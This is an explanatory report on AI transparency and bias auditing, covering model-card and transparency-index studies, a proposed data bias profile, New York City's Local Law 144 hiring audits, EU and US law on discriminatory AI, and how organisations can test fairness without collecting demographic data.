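The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

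Part of the fall may come from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and tightened the criteria for several existing ones. The set of companies also changed. But some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has. They published many test results but often didn't describe the methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. The index measures disclosure, so a company could score highly and still have a biased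 model.

Smaller developers often publish much less. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) had four people check the model cards of 500 popular models on Hugging Face that classify the sentiment of a text. Of these cards, 96% contained nothing about bias, risks and limitations, and 68% nothing about the training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool filled in only 19.5% of the model-card information it looked for, and it found a named dataset for 39% of models, though it may have missed information that a person would have found.

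Other samples look better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60 of 100 varied model cards addressed bias and fairness, though often superficially. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. These studies chose different models and applied different standards, so their results can't be combined into a single compliance rate. A keyword search, for instance, would count a card containing only the statement "this model may be biased".

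A detailed card is also weak evidence of a good model. Kadasi and colleagues found that better-documented models were much more popular but only slightly more accurate. They also conclude that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, but this goes further than their evidence because they often tested the models on different data than the developers had used. A developer could honestly report a score of 90% on hotel reviews for a model that scores 70% on tweets.

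Auditors' reports also omit information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. No report specified when its findings would expire. These were mostly general evaluations of capabilities and safety, so reports on bias might score differently.

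### Measuring bias in the training data

Most datasheets describe data in words. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, propose adding a "data bias profile" made up of three numbers. They had the EU's AI Act in mind, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination but does not specify how. The numbers are:

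- Representation difference: the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Separation difference: how much better a model trained on the data distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones for the advantaged group. A large value may be a sign of label bias, meaning that the recorded outcomes are wrong more often for one group.
- Proxy strength: how well the other inputs together predict the protected attribute, measured by AUC.

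The separation difference is the average of two differences. The first is the difference between the AUCs within each group. The second is the difference between how often the model ranks an advantaged person with a good outcome above a disadvantaged person with a bad one, and how often it ranks a disadvantaged person with a good outcome above an advantaged person with a bad one. If the AUCs are 0.85 and 0.80, and the rates for the mixed pairs are 0.90 and 0.70, the separation difference is (0.05 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.125.

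To find out which problems matter most, Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data of seven datasets on purpose and left the test data alone. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of their favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They then measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model correctly identified. The table shows four of their results:

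| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Gap with original data | Gap with the whole group removed | Gap with 20% of favourable outcomes changed | Gap with all of them changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
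| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap in most datasets, and in several, even removing the whole group made little difference. Wrong outcomes did far more damage, especially where the other inputs revealed who belonged to the group.

An example shows why proxies make label bias worse. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are women and 90% of both sexes repay, but the records wrongly list 20% of the women who repaid as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is then 72% for women and 90% for men. A model will learn those two rates if its inputs reveal sex, but if they carry no information about sex, it will predict 81% for everyone, and the error will lower the prediction equally for women and men.

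When 20% of favourable outcomes were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training often produced a smaller gap than including it. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, carefully checked data about disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it is more useful than in training.

The profile is a proof of concept and has no thresholds for acceptable bias. It also cannot distinguish wrong records from real differences between groups. A repayment rate of 72% for women might be correct, and someone would have to check the original loans to find out. On the reoffending data, the separation difference barely changed even when the researchers added label bias.

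### What New York City's audit computes

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law requires the auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

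If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men and 60 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 60 / 140, or 0.43.

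The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. Auditors may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude many combinations of race and sex.

City guidance also allows a vendor to combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge different positions too, which is how disparities in individual pymetrics positions disappeared from the company's overall figures. An employer that has already used a tool must contribute its own data before relying on a pooled audit, but those data may not visibly change the result. Suppose the pool contains 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and half of each group was selected. If one employer contributed 250 of the women and rejected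 all of them instead of half, women's selection rate would fall only from 50% to 49.75%, and the impact ratio would be 0.995.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tools. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only when a tool's output replaces human judgement or substantially outweighs other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has ignored the law.

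The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it.

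### European and American law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act treats hiring and credit scoring as high-risk uses. It will require developers to manage risks, document their systems and check their data for bias. The developers of most hiring and credit systems will assess their own compliance instead of using an independent auditor. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply.

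American federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In September the EEOC decided to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new position on credit and the EEOC's plan to rescind its hiring guidelines are part of the same shift.

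Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man alleges that a software company's screening tools led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim, without deciding whether the tools discriminated. An audit under Local Law 144 would not help to settle the claim, because the law's audits do not cover age.

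Some states have gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, and that legislators have been working on more requirements for testing and transparency. The state's rules, in force since October 2025, do not require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how well and how recently, and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test seriously and act on what they find, which a duty to publish one ratio does not.

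Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact. The legislature then postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026, and in 2026 took up a narrower replacement centred on notices and explanations.

### Proving equal treatment without the data

The law often discourages or bars organisations from collecting the group data that impact ratios and data bias profiles require. In the United States, Regulation B requires home mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, but it generally forbids asking for most other personal loans. A bank could therefore have the records to compare its mortgage decisions by race but not its car loan decisions.

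Regulation B makes an exception for self-tests, letting a lender ask for this information in a study designed specifically to check its own compliance. In Europe, data protection law gives special protection to information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not about sex or age. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

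The conflict can be reduced by having different people make and audit the decisions. An employer could ask applicants about race in a separate survey and store the answers where neither the hiring model nor the recruiters can see them. An auditor would then match the answers to the decisions and report only the totals, so the employer could still test whether its outcomes were fair.

However, some applicants do not answer voluntary surveys, and their absence can distort the impact ratio. Suppose 400 men and 400 women answer, and the employer selected 60% of the men and 51% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.85. Another 600 men and 600 women do not answer. If the employer selected 60% of those men but only 40% of those women, the true ratio for all 2,000 applicants is 0.74. New York City requires the published summary to state how many people were left out because their group was unknown.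 A reader would therefore know that 1,200 applicants were missing, but not that the true ratio was lower.

Companies also have a reason not to ask people for demographic data, because a company without it is much harder to accuse of a disparity. Bommasani and colleagues could find disparities only because pymetrics had collected and shared this data, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing either. The mortgage rule removes this incentive by requiring every lender to ask, though applicants may decline to answer.
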